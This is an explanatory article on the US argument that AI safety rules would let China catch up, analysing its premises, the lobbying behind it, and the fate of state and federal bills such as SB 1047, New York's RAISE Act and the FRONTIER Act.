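# Competition with China and the debate over AI safety regulation

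## What is the claim that safety rules would help China catch up in AI?

Opponents of AI safety rules in the United States often argue that the rules would slow American developers and let Chinese ones catch up. These rules are legal duties, such as risk assessments, incident reports and audits, meant to prevent severe harm. In the following sections, "the competition argument" means the claim that such duties should be lightened, delayed or waived because of China.

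Opponents of a New York AI safety bill made this claim in November 2025. The state legislature had passed the RAISE Act, which would require safety reports from the companies that build the most powerful AI systems, and the governor had not yet decided whether to sign it. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, announced that it would spend millions of dollars against Alex Bores, the assembly member behind the bill, who was running for Congress. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, told CNBC (2025) that the bill would "slow American progress and open the door for China". A longer version of their statement, in TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, adds that such bills "undermine our national security".

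Bores and his co-sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, replied that they had drafted the bill to avoid stifling innovation (Newsio, 2025). Bores lost his primary in June 2026, but the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the China argument. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same act, and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) cautions against reading the result as a simple victory for the industry's money.

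### The four premises

Moffatt and Vlasto's claim is one sentence long. Spelled out so that the conclusion actually follows, it has four premises:

1. The rules would slow domestic developers appreciably.
2. Chinese developers are close enough behind, and unconstrained enough, to use the time.
3. The lost lead would cost more than the risk that the rules remove.
4. No other measure would protect the lead at lower cost.

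The "lead" is the time between one country reaching a level of AI capability and the other reaching it. The New York statement includes the first two premises almost word for word and alludes to the third in its line about national security. It omits the fourth premise, which is usually left out.

The first premise depends heavily on which rule is at issue. A 2026 Utah bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would halt all training of advanced systems until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. That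 bill is meant to slow developers, whereas any slowdown from the Utah bill would be a side effect whose size would have to be measured.

The effect on America's lead also depends on how a rule slows companies down. As an invented example, a rule that delays each release by two weeks, while work on the next model continues, would shrink the lead by two weeks, once. A rule that makes all development 5% slower would leave developers about five weeks behind where they would have been after two years, and the loss would keep growing. People who say that a rule "slows" American companies rarely specify which kind of slowing they mean.

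The second premise is that Chinese developers are close behind American ones and able to use a delay to catch up. The argument needs both parts to be true. If Chinese developers were ten years behind, a few weeks' delay in California would change nothing. If they were close behind but short of computing chips, or held up by their own government's rules, they might be unable to use the delay. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reports that a US Commerce Department analysis put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the American frontier. That estimate doesn't show whether Chinese developers could use a delay.

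Someone can accept both of these premises and still want the rule, because the third premise is a comparison between the harm from a shorter lead and the harm the rule would prevent. A person who thinks the rule would prevent a very large harm will accept a good deal of lost time. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports that Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, wrote that America should aim to win, "provided that the race can be won safely", and that she proposes a negotiated freeze with China on training and releasing new models.

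If the government can protect the American lead in a way that sacrifices less than dropping a safety rule would, the competition argument gives no reason to drop the rule. Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, holds roughly this position. Axios reports that in the same week, the company called for tighter limits on chip sales to China and stronger defences against the theft of American technology, and supported SB 315, an Illinois bill that would require safety reports from companies like itself.

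In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects three assumptions he finds in it: that a burst of speed from deregulation produces a durable lead, that safety rules hold innovation back, and that racing ahead without them makes a country more secure. The second and third assumptions match the first and third premises above, and none matches the fourth. The first assumption is in tension with the second premise, because the closer Chinese developers are, the more a delay matters and the less any lead can be expected to last. A defender of the argument therefore has to explain why a lead that a few weeks of paperwork could endanger is still worth a great deal. One possible answer is that a short lead at the right moment could matter enormously.

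### The actors and their vocabulary

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now also known as SpaceXAI. In September 2026 their heads and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump on internal and external safety auditing. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary. These developers build frontier models, the most capable models at a given date. Anthropic's Mythos was one in the first half of 2026. A model can lose that status within months, so legislators tend to use a more stable measure in statutes, the amount of computation used in training. Utah's HB 286 and the main frontier AI bill in the US House both set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

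The best-known Chinese AI companies are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. All three have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. For example, a hospital in Brazil can run a DeepSeek model on its own machines without an account, and DeepSeek cannot later withdraw it.

Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI safety, so states have been writing their own. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Much of the American dispute is therefore about which level of government should write the rules. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026 by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is an example of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Its original text would stop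 states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) points out that those subjects were the core of Utah's HB 286, so Utah could not have imposed that bill's requirements under the original text.

A federal floor sets a national minimum and lets stricter state rules stand. If a federal law gave developers 30 days to report an incident, Utah could still require a report within 15 days under a floor, but not under full preemption. On 19 November 2026, Trahan published an outline, without bill text, that would turn the FRONTIER Act's clause into a floor. Ted Lieu has said he would reject any bill that makes the federal standard a ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). His position may matter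 more after Congress changes in January 2027, when the Democrats take control and he joins the House Democratic leadership.

The White House has pushed for a light national standard and opposed state rules. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In February 2026, the administration wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that HB 286 was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote, but it died in the Senate.

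The administration also runs the export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad or giving remote access to them. A Commerce Department rule on these exports took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, it requires sellers to get a licence for certain shipments to data centers outside China that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Export controls bind chip sellers and data center operators but put no safety duty on American AI developers, which is why they come up so often as the alternative in the fourth premise.

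The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) do much of the public testing. Both test models but do not regulate companies.

### Four different remedies

Some people who accept the argument want no safety rules at all. In a September 2026 post, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI (reproduced in TheWrap's *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart*). This is the most demanding version of the argument, because the four premises would have to hold for every possible rule, even the least burdensome reporting requirement.

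Others want to regulate later. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson that same month to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. Johnson told CNN that if Congress rushed into an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". Taken literally, that is an objection to haste. *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) describes his position more broadly, as the view that China would overtake the United States if the government began to regulate AI development at all. Abiri calls the general attitude "win first, tidy up later". Unless its supporters have some idea of when the race would be won, delaying a rule is hard to distinguish from having no rule.

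Leading the Future, which fought New York's bill on these grounds, has also used the argument for a third purpose, to support uniform national rules. It told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that it would back candidates who support a "clear, consistent national framework" in order to win the race against China. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, described the question at a December 2026 panel as whether there is "a harmonized national approach or not". In this version, the first premise concerns only the extra cost of differing state laws, not the cost of regulation itself, so one strict national law would meet the objection.

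The last remedy is a rule with exemptions. Duties under the FRONTIER Act as introduced would vary with the size of the developer, and Obernolte presented the bill as a way to keep the United States "the global leader in AI", as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. An exemption for small companies fits the competition argument oddly, because it protects newcomers but applies the full rule to the few large developers whose lead over China is supposed to be at stake. Exempting those large developers would follow more directly from the argument's premises, but the rule would then have very little effect.

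### Three contests called a race

In the same September post, Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" but did not say what there was to win. The word "race" covers at least three contests: who has the most capable model, whose AI the world uses most in offices, schools and software products, and who has the military advantage, including in cyberattack and surveillance.

Speakers slide between them easily. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, did so at a hearing in December 2026, which IANS's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI* covers. He worried that "the best AI isn't American", then that Chinese models would become "the default", then that AI-assisted cyberattacks would cripple American infrastructure. (Khanna, it should be said, wants more regulation. He called for a treaty with mandatory audits and a global pause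 on self-improving AI, so dread of losing to China does not by itself put anyone in the camp against rules.)

The first two premises concern the most capable models. Safety rules for frontier developers can affect how fast the best American models improve, and the eight-month figure estimates only the gap between those models and the best Chinese ones. The third premise is mostly about military advantage and worldwide use, because those are the areas where losing the lead would do harm. The fourth premise depends on the kind of competition. Export controls can keep chips from a Chinese laboratory, but they do not make a bank in Nairobi choose an American model over a free Chinese one.

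So the argument assumes that the country with the best model will also have the most widely used models and the stronger military. This is plausible, but it could be wrong. A model some months behind the frontier may spread further because it is free to download. A military may also go without the best model made in its own country. Anthropic refused to remove safety restrictions for the US Defense Department, TheWrap reports, and Trump then ordered the government to phase out the company's products.

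## Who makes this argument, and what exemptions do they ask for?

American technology executives were warning about Chinese competitors years before anyone proposed a safety rule for frontier models. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data, he told them that if America restricted work on facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese companies with different rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation of the argument's history, also repeats a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) One of the officials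 later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used the warning about China to argue against AI safety rules in general in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He considers five other risks that people attribute to AI and dismisses four, including extinction and mass unemployment. He accepts the fifth, that AI will help bad people do bad things, but thinks existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI can deal with it. He then turns to what he calls the greatest risk, that China "wins global AI dominance" and the West does not. He wants companies of every size to build "as fast and aggressively as they can", and open-source AI to face no regulatory barriers.

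Andreessen puts the danger that safety rules might prevent at close to nothing before he turns to China, so almost any lost lead would outweigh it. The essay doesn't help a reader who thinks the danger is substantial to weigh it against the loss of a lead. Andreessen also has money at stake, since his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups. In a marginal note, Jacobs complains that Andreessen questions the motives of people paid to worry about AI and never examines his own.

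Andreessen has spoken openly about how well the argument works in Washington. *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’* (Mollman, 2023) reports his account of two conversations with the same official. In the first, the government hates the technology companies and wants to damage them. In the second, China has come up, and the official wants American AI companies to succeed.

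### Paris, the White House consultation and the Senate

Vice President JD Vance made the argument at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists avoiding excessive regulation as one of his four priorities. The Washington Times (2025) reported him saying that AI's future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also accused "some authoritarian regimes" of stealing AI and using it for surveillance and military purposes, according to Grabien's transcript, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. Vance was stating a general policy and asked for no particular exemption. His ties to the industry are mostly political. Transformer reports that he worked at one of the investor Peter Thiel's venture capital firms and that Thiel gave $15 million to support his 2022 Senate campaign.

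The companies were more specific a month later, when they answered a White House request for suggestions for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI's submission, signed by its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2025), is unusual because it explains how a state safety law could help China. OpenAI argues that state laws are "easier to enforce with domestic AI companies than PRC-based companies", so American developers would carry a burden that Chinese ones escape. The argument has some merit, because a California prosecutor can fine a company in San Francisco far more easily than one in Hangzhou. But it also applies to federal law, though Washington has more ways than Sacramento to put pressure on a foreign company. OpenAI also doesn't estimate the size of the burden.

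OpenAI proposed that companies let the Commerce Department test their models "on a purely voluntary and optional basis" in return for relief from state AI bills, of which it counted 781 introduced that year. The relief would include preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models, and OpenAI's example is California's SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill. In its submission, OpenAI attaches this preemption to a "sandbox", or test scheme, for start-ups, but then says that it would help "AI companies of all sizes", which would include OpenAI.

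The same document also cites competition with China to support requests unrelated to safety. It warns that if Chinese developers can train on copyrighted works and American ones can't, "the race for AI is effectively over". The New York Times was suing OpenAI over that kind of training. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission and found China invoked in support of every proposal.

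In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google asks for nearly the same preemption but says much less about China. The response mentions a "global AI competition", but its chapter on domestic policy mentions China only as a country whose companies hold a growing number of American patents. Google's stated reason is that fifty different sets of rules would slow development, a concern worth considering even if China had no AI industry. Google also wanted a lighter chip export rule than the Biden administration's, which was aimed directly at China. It objected that the rule put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers, of which Google is one.

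Support for preemption extends well beyond the AI developers. Business Roundtable, which represents the chief executives of large American companies, asked for it in its *Response to Request for Information on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that state laws threatened innovation and "U.S. global leadership".

In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". That spring Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. According to Abiri, its supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without it. Cruz wanted AI companies to be able to apply for waivers from federal rules, and in September he introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would allow this. His stake is political, because a national AI law would probably have to pass through his committee,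 and he has no product of his own to exempt.

### Sacks and Trump in 2026

David Sacks was Trump's "AI czar" and now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He is also a technology investor, and Transformer lists Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI among his investments. In June 2026 he said that America could lose the AI race to China if it created an "FDA for AI", a federal agency that would approve models before release as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," he said, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He still wanted Congress to agree on a single national rulebook, and he conceded that some frontier models raise serious cybersecurity concerns.

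The next month Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which topped a coding leaderboard. "This is how you lose the AI race," Sacks wrote, blaming bans on new data centers, state regulation and the push for federal approval of new models. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) suggests that he was answering Anthropic, which had proposed five weeks earlier that the government be able to block models that fail independent safety tests.

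Kimi K3 is evidence that Chinese developers are close to American ones, but it is poor evidence of how much a federal approval requirement would slow American developers, because no such requirement existed while Moonshot was building the model. Sacks had made the same argument about DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, saying it proved Trump right to rescind a Biden order that had "hamstrung American AI companies". By July 2026 that order had been gone for eighteen months, and Chinese models were still gaining on American ones. They might have gained more under stricter American rules, but neither release is evidence of that.

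The investor Vinod Khosla agreed with Sacks and added that immigration policy was scaring away talent, while the AI critic Gary Marcus wanted Congress to investigate, pointing to how much more American companies spend than Chinese ones (TNW's *Trump’s AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows “how you lose the AI race”*). Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg columnist who thought China's advances could be a "gift" to American AI companies because they strengthened the case against regulation.

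Trump's own request has changed. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* reports that in November 2025 he wanted Congress to replace state laws with one federal standard to keep America ahead of China. By September 2026 he wanted no guardrail except a capable president, although he signed the voluntary auditing accord later that month. Transformer reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to his inauguration fund, as did Altman personally. The gifts show that the companies wanted his goodwill, but not that he changed a policy in return.

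### How the exemptions work in law

The moratorium the House passed in 2025 would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, which is longer than GPT models have existed. It set no federal safety standard to replace the state rules. A softer version lets states keep their AI laws but denies federal broadband funds to those that do, which puts the most pressure on states that badly need the money. Reason found this funding condition in both a Senate version of the moratorium and a leaked draft of Trump's executive order.

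Preemption has no end date and requires a statute, as OpenAI's submission acknowledges in a footnote. A president can tell the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, but the department has to show that each law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. Preemption's effect on safety depends on what Congress puts in place of the state rules. A federal standard would give developers a single set of duties, but preemption without one would leave them with none on frontier safety, because no federal statute currently imposes any.

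Waivers excuse particular companies from rules that otherwise stay in force. Under Cruz's SANDBOX Act, a company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to have a federal rule waived or modified for two years, explaining the risks and how it would limit them. With renewals, the waiver could last ten years. The bill covers only federal rules, which include no general safety duties for frontier developers, so it would mainly affect uses of AI that agencies already regulate, such as those in medicine or banking. That might help American AI spread faster, but it would do little for the lead of the best American models over the best Chinese ones. OpenAI's proposed sandbox would instead protect companies from state rules for frontier developers.

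A carve-out defines a law's scope to exclude developers below some size or models of some kind. An exemption for small developers would suit the start-ups that Andreessen Horowitz invests in. An exemption for open-weight models would also cover models from the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek unless the law distinguishes by nationality, which is awkward for the competition argument.

That problem arose in practice after the release of Kimi K3. Dean Ball, who had left the White House for OpenAI, made remarks about open-weight models that Sacks took as an attempt to use regulation against competitors. Sacks replied that "weaponizing regulatory uncertainty as a competitive tool should be completely unacceptable" (it-daily's *Debate on Open-Weight Models*). The principle he was defending was helping a Chinese company at the time. Meanwhile, American AI companies were asking Washington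 to regulate distillation, the training of Chinese models on the outputs of American ones, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026).

Voluntary commitments replace legal requirements with promises. Trump's executive order of mid-2026, for example, set up a framework through which companies can share certain advanced models with the government before release, but they can decline without breaking the law. OpenAI's 2025 submission proposed protecting companies from state law if they volunteered for testing. It doesn't specify how much testing would count as taking part, or whether a company that withdrew would lose the protection.

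### The paid campaigns

Technology companies and investors have paid to spread this argument. Transformer reports that Andreessen Horowitz paid for stopsb1047.com, a website that said SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged Californians to contact their legislators. In 2025 the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance "to surge ahead". In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, the committee that campaigned against Alex Bores in New York. It raised over $100 million, and its declared targets include policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

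This is good evidence of who paid to spread the message. It says little about whether the message changed anyone's vote.

Transformer has its own stake, which it discloses. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks that has close links to Anthropic. Supporters of regulation spend money too. Weber and Renbarger (2026) reported in July that Anthropic was doubling its spending with a super PAC that favors AI regulation. Sacks accuses companies that want stricter rules of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect them from competition. Reason argues similarly that Anthropic, as a company with a large legal department, can cope with rules that would shut out a start-up.

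Both sides have interests at stake, but that doesn't make either side wrong about how far behind Chinese models are or whether a reporting duty slows a developer down. An interest is a reason to look for an independent figure, which may still support the claim. Sacks gave no method for his estimate of six to nine months, and as an investor he had a reason to make the lead sound fragile, yet the Commerce Department's estimate of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro falls inside his range.

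Companies' interests also explain much of the dispute over export controls, but they don't settle which side is right. Nvidia and Anthropic each say their policy is the way to beat China. Nvidia, which sells chips, calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and sells no chips, wants the controls tightened.

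### Disagreement among people who want to beat China

Conservatives who agree that America must win the AI race disagree about how state laws affect its chances. R Street Institute's *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness*, published in July 2025, argues that they hurt them. (The Manhattan Institute's magazine, City Journal, ran the same article, so the two count as one source.) The article cites more than 1,000 pending state and local measures, about a quarter of them in California, New York, Colorado and Illinois, and a survey that found 57 different definitions in state proposals. It argues that small companies will struggle with contradictory requirements and that Congress should step in quickly.

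Much of this evidence isn't about frontier safety. Most state bills never become law, and the article's best example, Colorado's act, deals with algorithmic discrimination. Colorado's governor conceded when signing the act that it would "create a complex compliance regime", but that is a cost of using AI in areas such as hiring. The article doesn't connect that cost to how quickly the best American models improve.

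That December, the Heritage Foundation, also conservative, published the opposite view. *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* (Dorsey, 2025) argues that the race depends on who gets people to use AI. China can order its citizens to adopt it, but America has to persuade them, and the paper contends that people are easier to persuade when they know that rules exist. Dorsey cites surveys in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, think AI products do more good than harm, and 81% of respondents said that laws on responsible use would make them more willing to trust AI.

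The surveys only partly support her. People who say a law would increase their trust in AI may not use it more once the law passes. The Chinese figure also doesn't fit her explanation well, since a public that likes AI so much hardly needs to be ordered to use it.

Both pieces would accept a national framework, but they differ over what Congress should do first. Dorsey wants federal standards in place before Congress displaces any state law, because preempting first would leave people, including children using AI chatbots, exposed in the meantime. R Street regretted the loss of the moratorium, which would have stopped the states immediately. If Congress preempts first, companies have less reason to accept a federal standard afterwards, because they already have the relief they wanted. But if Congress waits until it can agree on a standard, state laws keep accumulating, possibly for years.

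Other Republicans object on constitutional grounds. Reason reports that Representatives Marjorie Taylor Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy opposed putting preemption in the annual defense bill because they saw it as federal overreach. Their objection doesn't depend on whether the competition argument is right about China.

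## What happened to the safety bills it was used against?

Opponents first used the competition argument in a major fight over a frontier safety bill in California in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. That August, investors and companies with a stake in the outcome wrote to state officials to oppose it.

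Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up to the most advanced American AI models", and that this made it "the worst time" for new burdens. As evidence, it cited a New York Times article from about a week earlier. The firm then raised seven objections to the bill under separate headings, and none of the headings concerns China. It mentioned China only once more, in a warning that developers might leave California for other states or countries.

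The firm's warning that developers could avoid the bill's burdens "by moving out of state" weakens its claim about the national lead. If a company moves from San Francisco to Austin, California loses jobs and tax revenue, but the company is still American, and Chinese developers gain only the time the move takes.

OpenAI (2024) mentioned China once, when it argued that a federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage. Its main objection was that federal agencies, which have the expertise, should handle risks such as chemical and biological weapons. The next day, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, without mentioning China. It called the bill premature and worried about small businesses that build on open-source models. Several California Democrats in Congress also wanted a veto. They wrote that methods for understanding and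 regulating AI were still in their infancy, as Government Technology reported.

Wiener had already changed the bill a good deal. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, who worked for a group that supported the bill, lists the changes. Several match complaints Andreessen Horowitz had made two weeks earlier. The firm had objected that company officers would have to certify risks under penalty of perjury, that a new state Frontier Model Division would have too much discretion, and that a start-up that modified someone else's large model would fall under the law. Wiener removed the perjury clause and the proposed division, and exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. He also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" against harm with a duty to take "reasonable care".

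Andreessen Horowitz wasn't alone in making these complaints. Wiener said he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. But none of the amendments answered the objection about China, and it is hard to think of one that could have. If any new burden is a mistake while Chinese developers are catching up, making the burden lighter doesn't remove the objection. OpenAI and the Chamber both wrote after the amendments and still opposed the bill.

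Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting and that it was not based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. He worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public and said that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he did not mention China.

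Some of Newsom's reasons for the veto contradict the opponents' case. Andreessen Horowitz thought the bill would reach too many developers, whereas Newsom thought it might miss dangerous ones. OpenAI thought states should leave national security to Washington. Newsom disagreed with people who said California had no role in national security, and said a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. His demand for evidence is closer to what the congressional Democrats had asked for. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, praised the veto because she thought rules should rest on empirical data, though she also wanted Washington to write them (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024).

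Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require audits or impose a general duty of reasonable care. Newsom presented the law as proof that California could protect the public while its AI industry grew.

The two decisions are worth comparing because the governor and the bills' author were the same, but Chinese competition was stronger the second time. DeepSeek's R1 had alarmed Washington in January 2025, and OpenAI had since cited China in asking the White House to override state rules on frontier models. If fear of Chinese developers had been Newsom's main reason for the veto, he would have had more reason to veto SB 53. The change in the bill's favor was its milder text. A defender of the competition argument can reply that the text was milder partly because the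 earlier campaign had succeeded, and the comparison can't rule that out.

### New York, Illinois and Utah

New York's RAISE Act, the target of Leading the Future's campaign, is the clearest state case of opponents invoking China and then getting much of what they wanted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but only after the legislature's leaders agreed to amendments that rewrote it largely along the lines of California's law. The bill legislators passed in June would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

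Hochul said New York and California would now have a common benchmark while the federal government lagged behind. That addresses the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. Companies would have made that complaint even without a Chinese rival. She also signed the bill despite the threat of a lawsuit, about a week after President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

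Illinois went ahead with its bill despite the same threat. Its legislature had passed SB 315 by early June 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists it with the California and New York laws as enacted by October. Anthropic had supported the bill despite its worry about Chinese competition.

Utah's HB 286 is the frontier bill that the competition argument most plausibly helped to stop. It died after the White House opposed it, and the administration's general case against state AI laws relies heavily on competition with China. Any effect the argument had was indirect, though, and Republican legislators may have deferred to a president of their own party regardless of his reasons.

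The defeat may also be temporary. The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary in June by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast. He told a panel in December that he would bring the bill back in the coming session, Keith reports.

Calls for consistent regulation that didn't mention China have also failed to stop AI bills. In May 2026, the technology trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont signed it anyway, Broadband Breakfast reports.

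### The moratorium and the defense bill

In Congress, people who invoked China were mostly trying to pass a ban on state AI rules. The House approved a ten-year moratorium in May 2025 as part of a much larger budget bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter version with exceptions for laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal, saying Congress couldn't block states from protecting their citizens until it had passed its own protections, such as a children's online safety law.

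On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Fewer senators had rejected the competition argument than that margin suggests. Cruz himself voted for removal. Once Blackburn had withdrawn, the moratorium was going to lose, and its remaining supporters had nothing to gain from a recorded vote for it. The objections that defeated it concerned children, artists and the powers of states, so few senators needed to decide whether Chinese developers were close behind.

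The White House and its allies tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill, where an argument about China fit naturally. Several House Republicans objected to federal overreach. The attempt failed, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) notes. The defense act that Congress passed that December included provisions on how the military and the intelligence agencies assess and use AI, but it did not change the states' powers.

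### The executive order and its results

Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025. This is the only case here in which the decision-maker gave competition with China as a central reason. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that he presented a single national framework as the way to keep pace with China. David Sacks added that the administration would leave state laws on children's online safety alone, a concession to the objection that had helped defeat the moratorium.

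The order set up the Justice Department's task force and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Governors of both parties objected. Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, said "an executive order can't block states". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, made the same legal point.

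By June 2026 the effort had stalled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia had pushed back, and Colorado's attorney general had threatened to sue. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which existing federal law would override a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission had no such power.

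xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that relies on notices to consumers. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The replacement is probably the order's most concrete result, but it is weak evidence about the competition argument, because Polis had doubted the original law from the start and that law never dealt with frontier safety.

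The White House sent Congress a legislative framework on 20 March 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, praised it for stressing American leadership. EPIC called it "light on protection". The framework had no legal force, so the administration still needed a bill.

### From a three-year freeze to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but not how people use them. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and admit outside auditors, a concession the 2025 moratorium did not include.

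Two large software and technology trade associations supported the draft. Consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American labor federation, attacked its preemption clause. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Ted Lieu and his fellow chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Then 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter warning that technology companies would "weaponize" the freeze in court. Fiefia, one of the signers, later objected to the length of the freeze, calling three years "a lifetime in AI".

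The sponsors divided the draft into 11 bills and put the safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with its narrower preemption clause. This brought the federal text closer to what supporters of state rules wanted, whereas earlier changes to the California and New York texts had favored people who wanted fewer rules.

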